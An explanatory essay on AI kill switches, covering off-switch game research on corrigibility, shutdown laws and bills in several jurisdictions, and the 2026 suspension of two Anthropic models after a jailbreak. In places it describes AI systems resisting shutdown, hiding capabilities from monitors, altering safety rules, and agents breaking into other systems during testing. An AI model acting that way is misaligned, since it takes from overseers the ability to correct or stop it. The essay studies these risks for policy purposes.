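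A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it is 90% sure the action is good, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 - 10*e*, so it defers only if the human's error rate *e* is below 0.1. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot defers only to a human who is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain the action is good won't defer to a human who sometimes makes mistakes.

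People would sometimes want an AI system to keep someone from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. But the same calculation would let an overconfident system override a competent adult. Designers can't solve this by making the system as unsure as possible about what people want, because it would then be useless to them.

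The result also assumes that the game lasts one round, the robot loses nothing by asking, the human knows everything the robot knows, and the robot calculates correctly. Later critics have relaxed these simplifying assumptions and found that deference often fails.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines the first two, along with the human's rationality. (CIRL is the mathematical framework behind the game, and a corrigible system lets people correct it or turn it off.) In the example, if asking takes up human time worth more than 4, the robot does better by acting without asking, even if the human never makes mistakes. Over several rounds, a robot that is switched off also loses later chances to learn and act.

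Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers programming errors. If a bug makes the robot 99% confident when it should be 60% confident, it will ignore anyone who is wrong more than once in a hundred decisions. In *New paper*, which announced Carey's paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says that shutdown should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified. This is a strong objection, because people need an off switch most when the rest of the system is faulty.

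Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether the robot would choose to get the human's answer. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid evidence because it can be misleading. A robot may also mishear the answer. If the human is wrong 30% of the time and noise reverses 30% of her answers, the robot receives the wrong answer 42% of the time, which is above the 40% limit. Neth adds that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value, so the game may not describe them.

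Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough if the robot has information she lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each. Not running it has a value of 0.

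| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with the old system | +3 | -5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer with the new system | -1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by refusing on the old system and agreeing on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The two do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. If the human could also see which system the code suited, always asking would yield 2, and the assistant would have no reason to bypass her. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving her only some of the missing information can make the assistant defer less, so partly improving oversight may backfire.

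Other researchers have tried to design agents that accept shutdown whatever their task. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. In response, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design that ranks safety goals strictly above the task. An agent with this design provably accepts shutdown in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game. Over longer periods, the proof only limits the probability of a violation, and the limit depends on how accurately the system has learned its goals.

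Some models have resisted being shut down in laboratory tests. But in many cases of the off-switch game, deferring is the better choice for an agent, so TechTarget's claim that an agent able to ignore a kill switch will always do so is too strong. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports the opposite problem in real deployments, where agents may obey a stop command without checking who sent it. An attacker could then halt the agency's scheduling with one forged message.

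*The Law of Stop* concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around, because nobody can count on the agent to cooperate. For the agency, this means cancelling the agent's credentials on a server that the agent cannot change and that checks that the person ordering the stop is authorized to do so.

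## What do laws and bills require?

Lawmakers can require developers to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems, let a public authority order shutdowns, or do both. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to have this ability but would not have created a power to order shutdowns.

The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to write down when it would carry out a shutdown and consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large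 computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down the machines a customer used for such models.

No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent danger to the public, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty would have been at most $10 million.

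Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so its shutdown duty never became law. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost rather than by how people use them, which could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but contains no shutdown duty.

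The table compares SB 1047 with the main measures elsewhere, as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Who is covered | What must be possible | Who may order a stop, and when | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train; large computing clusters | Full shutdown of training and of copies the developer controls | A court, by injunction | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
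| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for listed sensitive uses or in regulated products | The customer's staff can halt the system in a safe state | National authorities, if a system presents a risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Law; these duties apply from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of such models | No specific shutdown duty | The European Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Commission's powers apply since August 2026 |
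| US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Operators earning $500 million from a system that cost over $100 million in computing | Stop the model, cut off some or all users, shut down | The Homeland Security secretary, after a covered incident | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order | In committee |
| UK shutdown amendment | Data centre operators | Shut down a data centre or an AI system in it | A government minister, as a last resort | Left to regulations | Rejected by the government |
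| Montana Right to Compute Act | Deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure | Nothing specific; a risk management policy | Nobody | None specified | In force since 2025 |
| China's generative AI measures | Providers of generative AI to the public | Stop unlawful output; cut off users who break the law | Regulators, after a serious or uncorrected breach | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws | In force since 2023 |

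### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines risk analysis and resilience. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems. These include AI for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act closely follows standard risk analysis. The provider of a high-risk system must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then take measures until the residual risk is acceptable, and revise the analysis when data from actual use reveal something new.

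The home-care agency's scheduling service probably isn't high-risk if it assigns visits only by distance. If it also considers how quickly each nurse worked last month, it allocates tasks based on individual behaviour, which is on the list of high-risk uses in employment.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider has to build the button for the customer's staff to use. A supervisor at the agency could therefore stop the scheduling without waiting for the supplier, which the pharmacy in the earlier example could not do with its prescription reader. The button stops only that customer's system, and the underlying model keeps running for everyone else.

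Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this with redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a fallback is one way to comply but isn't required. A provider could instead comply with a sturdy system that rarely fails, and the agency would still have to pay for its own dispatchers.

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

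The Commission's power over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, already applies. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 was not written for emergencies, though. It sets no deadline in hours or days, and the Commission may begin with a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. The Act also doesn't require providers of these models to have a shutdown capability ready. A provider told to withdraw a model from Europe would have to identify its European users, which could be as hard as identifying American users was for Anthropic in June 2026.

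### Which companies the American bill would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House bill, would require a shutdown capability and create a power to order its use. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and put the Homeland Security secretary in charge, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

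The bill would apply only to companies that meet several tests. The computing power used to develop the company's AI system must be worth more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. The company must operate the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. The company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that operate or supply such systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

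The revenue test could leave out new models in the first months after release, when people know least about how they behave. A model released in September 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer would not be covered for it until 2028 at the earliest, unless officials treated it as the same technology as its predecessor.

Older models could also stop meeting the computing test as cloud prices fall. Suppose the computing behind a model is worth $120 million today. If prices fell by a fifth and officials applied the new price, the same computing would be worth $96 million, too little to meet the test.

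CISA could close both gaps by updating the definitions of who and what is covered, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would weigh the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, and the way developers make their models' weights available. The dollar figures are therefore a starting point, and the agency's definitions would determine coverage.

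The home-care agency's software supplier earns far too little to be covered, but a very large software company that builds a product on somebody else's model could be covered. That company could cut off its own customers' access to the product, but it could not stop the model, because the model's developer runs it.

### What those companies would have to be able to do

A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report an incident to the department within 15 days of learning of it.

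The bill requires CISA only to consider mandating its gentler measures. These would form a graduated system, in which a company could slow the model, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, or move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. CISA must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. Anadolu Agency describes limiting computing power and disabling individual capabilities as abilities that companies would be required to maintain, but the bill makes them compulsory only if CISA decides to.

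That discretion matters to customers like the home-care agency. CISA could require developers to prepare a move to an earlier model, which might let the agency keep scheduling, though less well, during an emergency. If it required only the four basic abilities, a developer could comply fully without giving its customers any substitute.

### What would count as an incident

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

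- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- there is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

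The bill gives four examples of the last kind. A system might disobey instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, alter its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights.

The threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million, which press summaries often mention, applies only to the second kind of incident. The others require no damage, so an order could come before anyone was hurt.

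The loss-of-control clause is very broad because it has no damage threshold. Suppose the agency's scheduling agent ran on a covered model and, to finish sooner, turned off a rule requiring a supervisor to approve changes to insulin visits. Nobody misses an injection, and the supervisor notices within the hour. Read literally, the clause still applies because an AI system altered an operational rule without authorisation, and the developer would have 15 days to report the incident after learning of it. Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so this one could not realistically lead to a nationwide shutdown. The reporting duty, however, applies regardless of severity unless CISA adds a threshold.

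The clause is also narrow in that the secretary cannot issue an order based only on the risk of an incident. In October, Lieu said a company must be able to turn off a system "if it's got capabilities you did not expect", according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. His bill would ensure that companies have this ability. But if testers found that a released model could design a new pathogen, and the model had neither hidden this capability nor used it, the secretary would have no incident on which to base an order.

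The American government has already taken models offline for a similar reason, using export controls. The Commerce Department imposed the controls on Anthropic in June and lifted them later that month. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one of its models. H.R. 9917 would not have applied, since a report about a weak safeguard is not a covered incident.

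The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach either. Its covered incidents exclude those in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in an internal OpenAI evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. DW also concludes that the mechanism would not stop a product in testing.

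A government lawyer could reply to the first point that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's computers are no longer in one. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still running. CISA could settle the question by rule, though it would be simpler for Congress to state that the exclusion ends when a system escapes from the test.

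### Orders, appeals and fines

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but does not need a judge's approval. The developer would carry out the order itself because, as Anadolu Agency points out, the government would not hold a switch or have direct access to the developer's servers.

The company must act as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell operators and users, as far as it can, how the order affects them, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review, and the secretary reports to Congress. The agency in our example would be entitled to an explanation but not to a minimum notice period.

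An appeal would not pause the order. Suppose the secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration. If it uses the whole 48 hours, the secretary has until the following Monday to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC to review the order, if it files within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so a company that had fixed the fault would depend on the secretary or the court to let it restart.

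A company would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules, and up to $20 million for defying an emergency order. The secretary would first have to give notice and a chance for a hearing, and the company wouldn't be penalized for a minor violation or technical defect that it corrects within 30 days.

The burden of these maximum fines depends heavily on a company's revenue. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, so the larger fine would be almost fifteen times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, the same fine is about 15% of daily revenue, and continuing to run the model would be profitable if the fine were the only consequence. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for that company, equal to 75 days of the American fine. The secretary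 can also refer a case to the attorney general, who can ask a court to intervene. For the richest companies, a court order is likely to matter more than the daily fine.

### The sponsors' reasons and the bill's progress

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions, and that existing law has not kept up. He cites the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Moran thinks AI should keep advancing but that people must remain able to control what they build. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, says it is needed because no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down.

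Lieu and Moran wrote the bill before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The U.S. House of Representatives print is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. News reports tied the bill to the breach because Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after the disclosure. The breach did add to Lieu's case for urgency. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said in August that Congress should pass the bill within the year because advanced models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks.

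Some supporters also see a kill switch as an alternative to slowing AI down. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, opposes a moratorium because he expects China to continue, but he said at the October event covered by MeriTalk that companies must be able to stop a system that goes rogue. This is the permissive, ex post reasoning that Marchant and Stevens recommended for AI in 2017. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, used the same phrase, "loss-of-control scenario", for a preventive purpose. It would have required developers of advanced AI to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme, according to the copy on congress.wiki.

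H.R. 9917 had not left the House Homeland Security Committee by late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session between the November elections and 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to introduce it again.

The bill's prospects may then improve. In January Lieu becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats also won majorities in both chambers. But a Republican president would still have to sign the bill. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support for mandatory kill switches in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain under divided government.

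Congress also has to decide how much to leave to the states. The rival FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, and Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum. In September, Oregon's governor ordered state officials to develop safeguards for AI purchases and to consider a kill switch for certain systems. A state can require a kill switch in the systems it buys without regulating AI developers.

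### What became of the British amendment

In Britain, campaigners tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill updates the security rules for essential services. In a Lords debate in July, recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister explained that the rules would cover large data centres as essential services in their own right. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would have gone much further.

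Under his proposal, ministers could have made regulations giving themselves last-resort powers to shut down a data centre, or an AI system in one, during an AI emergency. Operators would have had to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order and hold regular emergency exercises. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the government would have given operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a decision in the High Court. After a shutdown, a data centre would have had to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before resuming.

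The American bill lacks this last condition. The British proposal also put the duty on the data centre's owner, while H.R. 9917 puts it on the model's operator. A British minister could have acted against a stolen or open-weight model running in a British data centre, even though the model's original developer could not stop it. But the minister could not have acted against a model running on servers abroad, even if people in Britain were using it.

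Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including members of both main parties. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued that Britain isn't truly sovereign over AI if it cannot shut down a threat within its borders. The amendment was not in the bill when the Commons sent it to the Lords in June. MPs also voted 255 to 77 against a proposal for a national strategy on dependence on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

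The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones revived the idea in September. He called it a "vital safety net" that would let an accountable government halt a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. He and Baroness Kidron also proposed adding AI products and services to the digital services that the bill regulates. This was a probing amendment, which peers use to make ministers explain what a bill covers. The amendment paper from UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* explicitly mentions AI agents and large language models.

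The UK government rejected the kill switch within days. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere, according to the BBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

On 12 October, ministers announced that they would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including ways to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later they tabled their own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment aims to establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, but leaves the details to later regulations and consultation.

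Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Information about a foreign model is useful to British hospitals even while the model keeps running abroad, but switching it off only in Britain would not protect them from attackers who use it elsewhere. The clause is therefore compatible with the government's argument against the kill switch, which relied on the limits of acting only in Britain, even though the two seem inconsistent.

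MPs debated the bill again in late November, after the Lords had added the clause on AI agents. The clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. A security entrepreneur's opinion piece (Miller, *Cyber security*) reports that when a minister was asked for an example of such an incident, he replied that he might have to send one in writing. By then, the British proposal for a shutdown order had become a power to investigate after an incident. On the resilience curve, this power may help the country adapt after a failure, but it does not shorten the failure itself.

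Sobel also said in September that he would introduce a separate AI Security Bill, which would effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. The bill would be a precaution rather than a shutdown measure, because it would apply before such a system is built.

### Montana and China

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computing, though it often appears in lists of AI shutdown laws. Officials must show that any such restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. As introduced, the bill also required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return the infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time.

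The enacted version instead requires such operators to adopt a reasonable risk management policy that considers recognised standards, such as the NIST framework. NIST asks organisations to have a way to deactivate a system that performs badly, so a power company that follows its guidance would still have a shutdown capability, but a company that chose another framework might not. Montana's legislature thus replaced a resilience duty with a risk-analysis duty and left operators to decide whether to have a shutdown capability.

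China's regulators can already suspend AI services, though this power wasn't designed for loss of control. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also warn, restrict or cut off people who use the service for illegal activities. If a provider refuses to correct a breach, or the breach is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. The Cyberspace Administration can have other bodies take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

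The trigger in all these cases is a breach of the law, which in China includes broad restrictions on political content. An official would not have to show that an AI system had escaped anyone's control, and a system that escaped without producing unlawful content or breaking another rule may not be covered. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses the risk of people losing control of AI, but it is guidance with no penalties.

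Newer Chinese rules deal with AI that imitates human companions. A draft from December 2025 would have required such a service to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, in effect giving each user an off switch. Shortly before the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to turn off some of their agents without waiting for an order, as the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

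## Would a mandated kill switch prevent serious harm?

The closest thing to a real test of a mandated kill switch came in June 2026, when the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) describes this as apparently the first time Washington had done so to a commercial AI product. The government acted under export-control rules, which mostly cover transfers of goods, software and technical data. The episode is still some evidence of how a kill switch law would work, because an official gave an order, the company carried it out and customers lost a service.

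### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they shared one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a small group of trusted organisations, could use it to defend software.

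Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5 (a way of prompting it that gets round its safeguards) and told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak with White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. According to The Decoder, at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

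On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Accounts of the deadline differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Decoder counts the 90 minutes from about 5:20 p.m., when the written order arrived in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. By 9:59 p.m., according to AI Central's *Grounded*, programs that called either model were getting an error message.

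Restoring access to the models took much longer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that around 100 organisations were approved. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fable 5 had been unavailable for more than 18 days, after three days on the market.

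Lutnick's letter cited the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld and Shepardson). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how the jailbreak could turn Fable into something like a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and reluctantly used export controls when the company refused. Press reports added that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cautions that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never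 raised it.

Anthropic published its objections the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It still said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

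Anthropic later tested its claim about other models, and several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests while it was trying to get its own product back on sale, but some outsiders agreed with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

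The order named foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access, as did the Glasswing partners using Mythos 5 to protect critical infrastructure. One customer, the litigation-technology start-up Legion, sued the government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada, so according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* it would have lost some access even if Anthropic could have sorted its users by nationality.

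These customers did have a fallback. Anthropic's other models kept running, and the error message directed users to Opus 4.8. Somebody still had to switch each customer's software to the older model, but after three days few businesses can have depended on the new one for anything essential. The same order would have been much harder to cope with if hospitals and banks had been using the model for a year.

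### Speed, breadth and due process

Anthropic carried out the written order in less than five hours, though no law had required it to prepare for one. The government took longer to decide, since more than a day passed between Jassy's call and the shutdown. Restarting then took 18 days, more than 90 times as long as stopping. On a resilience curve, nearly all the lost function comes from those 18 days, so a law that speeds up shutdown orders but not their removal would not prevent most of that loss.

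The order removed the models from Americans whom the government didn't want to cut off, and it left other models available that could do the same things, if Anthropic's tests are right. R Street adds that a ban by nationality could never have worked well online, where foreign users can disguise their location and Americans can forward the answers to anyone. H.R. 9917, the American kill switch bill, doesn't depend on nationality, but it would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to cut off only some users. The company could carry out such an order only as precisely as it can identify its users.

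Barring Anthropic's foreign staff may also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein warned at the time that controls on the model itself could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The department did not let those employees use Mythos 5 again until 26 June. A better order would immediately exempt the people working on the fault.

The decision involved little formal process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the rules didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that the department had acted on the basis of a phone call and said it had evaluated the risks of spreading the model.

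Lawyers questioned whether the department had the power to issue the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule the department cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, but the order covered every foreign national. A user who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the model's weights or code, so it isn't clear that Anthropic exported anything. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but also questions whether it covers remote use. He notes that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, apparently because existing law didn't cover it.

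On 18 June, four representatives from both parties wrote to Lutnick, including Ted Lieu, who would introduce H.R. 9917 five weeks later. They asked what evidence and criteria he had used, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Lieu's bill would settle some of these questions by listing the incidents that justify an order and providing for appeals. But a company could formally object only after the order was issued, and the bill contains no test for lifting an order.

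June's events are weak evidence about whether a kill switch would stop a system that resists shutdown. Officials were worried about what people might do with the models, and nobody claimed that either model had acted on its own. Anthropic controlled the servers and was willing to obey. The fallback could even be a problem in a loss of control, because a runaway agent's harness could act on an error message that recommends another model, just as a customer's engineer could. If the harness switched to Opus 4.8, the agent would carry on with a slightly weaker model.

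No one can tell whether the shutdown prevented any harm. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak of concern that had led to harm. A defender of the order could answer that we would expect no harm if the government acted in time.

### Can an order arrive in time?

Adam Thierer, a fellow at R Street, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The timing of events in June supports his view. Lutnick's letter came a day after the warning, and an agent that took one action a second would have taken more than 16,000 actions between the letter's arrival and the first reported error messages.

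Supporters of the bill can answer that it also requires companies to have a shutdown capability, which they can use as soon as their monitoring detects trouble, without waiting for an order. The order is for cases in which a company hesitates or disagrees, as Anthropic did for several hours on 12 June. An order could also help against harm that builds over days, such as a fraud campaign run with a jailbroken model. For most kinds of covered incident, the secretary could issue the order before damage occurs.

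If an agent can do its damage within minutes, an official in Washington will act too late to prevent it. The developer's own monitoring might be fast enough if it can stop the system without waiting for staff to meet and decide.

### Copies and substitutes

A shutdown order cannot stop people from running model weights they have already downloaded or stolen, and Thierer writes that "American law does not govern Chinese systems". In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced the flaws. Anyone who wanted to repeat what Amazon's researchers did could have used Kimi while Fable was offline.

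This objection is weaker for a new model that is well ahead of the rest. Customers use such a model through its developer's servers and never receive the weights, so there may be no other copies to shut down. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate, a shutdown order could keep a dangerous new capability from most attackers for about that long. Defenders could use the time to repair their systems if they still had access to the model.

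Shutdown can also interrupt copying by distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Cutting off access stops the questions, but the rival keeps the answers it already has. Hoefer similarly defends early action on the grounds that a government can't take back a capability once it has spread. He contrasts a policy under which officials could restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something other models don't with one under which they could restrict any model that has a dangerous capability.

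The first policy avoids useless shutdowns, but officials need detailed knowledge of every rival model to apply it, and the capability may spread before they finish their analysis. The second is quicker and easier to run, but it could justify restricting almost any advanced model. H.R. 9917 follows neither policy, because it allows orders only after an incident. That would avoid many unnecessary orders, but an order could come too late to stop a capability from spreading.

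### What happens to the people who rely on the model?

Withdrawing a model takes it away from defenders as well as attackers. In their letter to Lutnick, the representatives noted that businesses, public agencies and researchers rely on these models, partly to find and repair weaknesses in software. The Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, but this did not affect any attacker using another model.

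The usual answer is to restrict the model rather than shut it down completely. A developer could disable one capability, slow the model down, or keep it running only for approved users. The Commerce Department did something like this on 26 June, when it let about 100 organisations regain access before everyone else. If it had drawn up that list before issuing the order, some of them might have avoided most of the interruption. H.R. 9917 would not guarantee customers any of these alternatives.

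Customers can prepare too. Marcus Burnside, in a law firm's blog post about the order, advises companies to identify which tasks depend on a single model and confirm that a comparable alternative exists. The home-care agency could keep a second developer's model ready for its scheduling agent. A second model from the same developer would have been enough in June, but it would not help if an order covered all of that developer's models.

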